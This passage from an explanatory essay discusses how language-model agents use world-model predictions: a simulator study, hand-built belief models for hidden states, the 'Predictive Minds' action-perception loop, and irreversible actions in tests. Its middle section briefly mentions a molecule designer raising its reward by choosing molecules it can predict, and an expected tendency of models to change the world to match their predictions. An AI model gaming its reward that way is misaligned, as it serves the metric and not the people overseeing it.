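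The study separates having a correct prediction from using it well more cleanly than any of the training studies. Part of the loss may come from the set-up, because the procedure described in the paper counts simulated steps towards the step limit, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real actions left. Agents that made more calls to the simulator also succeeded less often, but agents may call it more on harder tasks. GPT-4o assigned the reasons for success and failure, so those labels are only as reliable as its judgement. Nobody had trained the agents to use the simulator, and the newest of them, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models.

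These agents had to decide when to ask for a forecast, what to ask and what to do with the answer, whereas code ranked MLE-World's predictions. Their difficulties suggest that requesting and using forecasts is a separate skill, which a model can lack even when it has access to perfect ones.

Kumar and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same findings. They argue that a simulator gives an agent only part of the information it needs. A driver who wants to change lanes may simulate the manoeuvre with an empty blind spot and conclude that it is safe. If the driver knew that the blind spot was unobserved, the sensible next action would be to look. Kumar and colleagues built world models by hand that keep a probability for each place where a hidden object might be. Language models performed better in partly hidden environments when they could query these probabilities. Expected free energy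 includes this kind of information in its ambiguity and novelty terms, so an agent that only simulates where its actions lead would lack part of what the formula requires.

### The loop between output and perception

Active inference offers one explanation of why language models might not use predictions the way animals do. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models fit the framework in most respects but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. In their analogy, training is perception, because it adjusts the model to reduce its errors in predicting text, and the model's outputs are actions. Those outputs end up on websites, in programs and in the plans of people who follow the model's advice, so they change the world that future training texts describe. But a new model might be trained only once a year or so, and little of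 what the old model did comes back in a form the new one could recognise as its own actions.

Kulveit and colleagues were answering Pezzulo and others, who see a more fundamental difference. Pezzulo and others argue that living things learn their models through purposeful interaction, which gives the models meaning, whereas language models take theirs from recorded text. Kulveit and colleagues think the gap is a matter of degree and would shrink as developers shortened the loop. This could happen if later models train on published outputs, if developers fine-tune a model on its conversations, or if a model learns continuously while people use it. They expect a model in a tighter loop to become more aware of itself, much as a person watching dozens of security cameras could find out which figure on the screens is their own by waving a hand. They also expect a tendency to change the world to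 match the model's predictions, similar to how the molecule designer can raise its reward by picking molecules it can predict.

Agents that act and read the results close part of this loop. A coding agent runs a test, reads that it failed, edits the program and runs the test again, all within minutes. Kulveit and colleagues had already counted learning from the current context as a minimal version of the loop, and training in environments where a model's actions affect its reward as another. Reinforcement World Model Learning goes further by using the real effects of the model's own actions to change its weights. Kulveit and colleagues put most emphasis on feeding the effects of actions after release into further training, and that part of the loop usually remains open. Most agents lose what they learn from a failed command once it drops out of the context, unless somebody saves it.

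That part matters less for counterfactual depth, which concerns what an agent computes before it acts, not whether it learns permanently afterwards. A closed loop can even make prediction less necessary, because an agent that can run a command, read the error message and try something else may do well without ever anticipating an error. Richens and colleagues recall the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that an intelligent agent doesn't need an internal one. His advice works as long as mistakes do little harm and can be undone. But an agent can't see the result of deleting the only copy of a file or paying for an order without actually doing it, so tests with irreversible actions are better for finding predictions that guide its choice.
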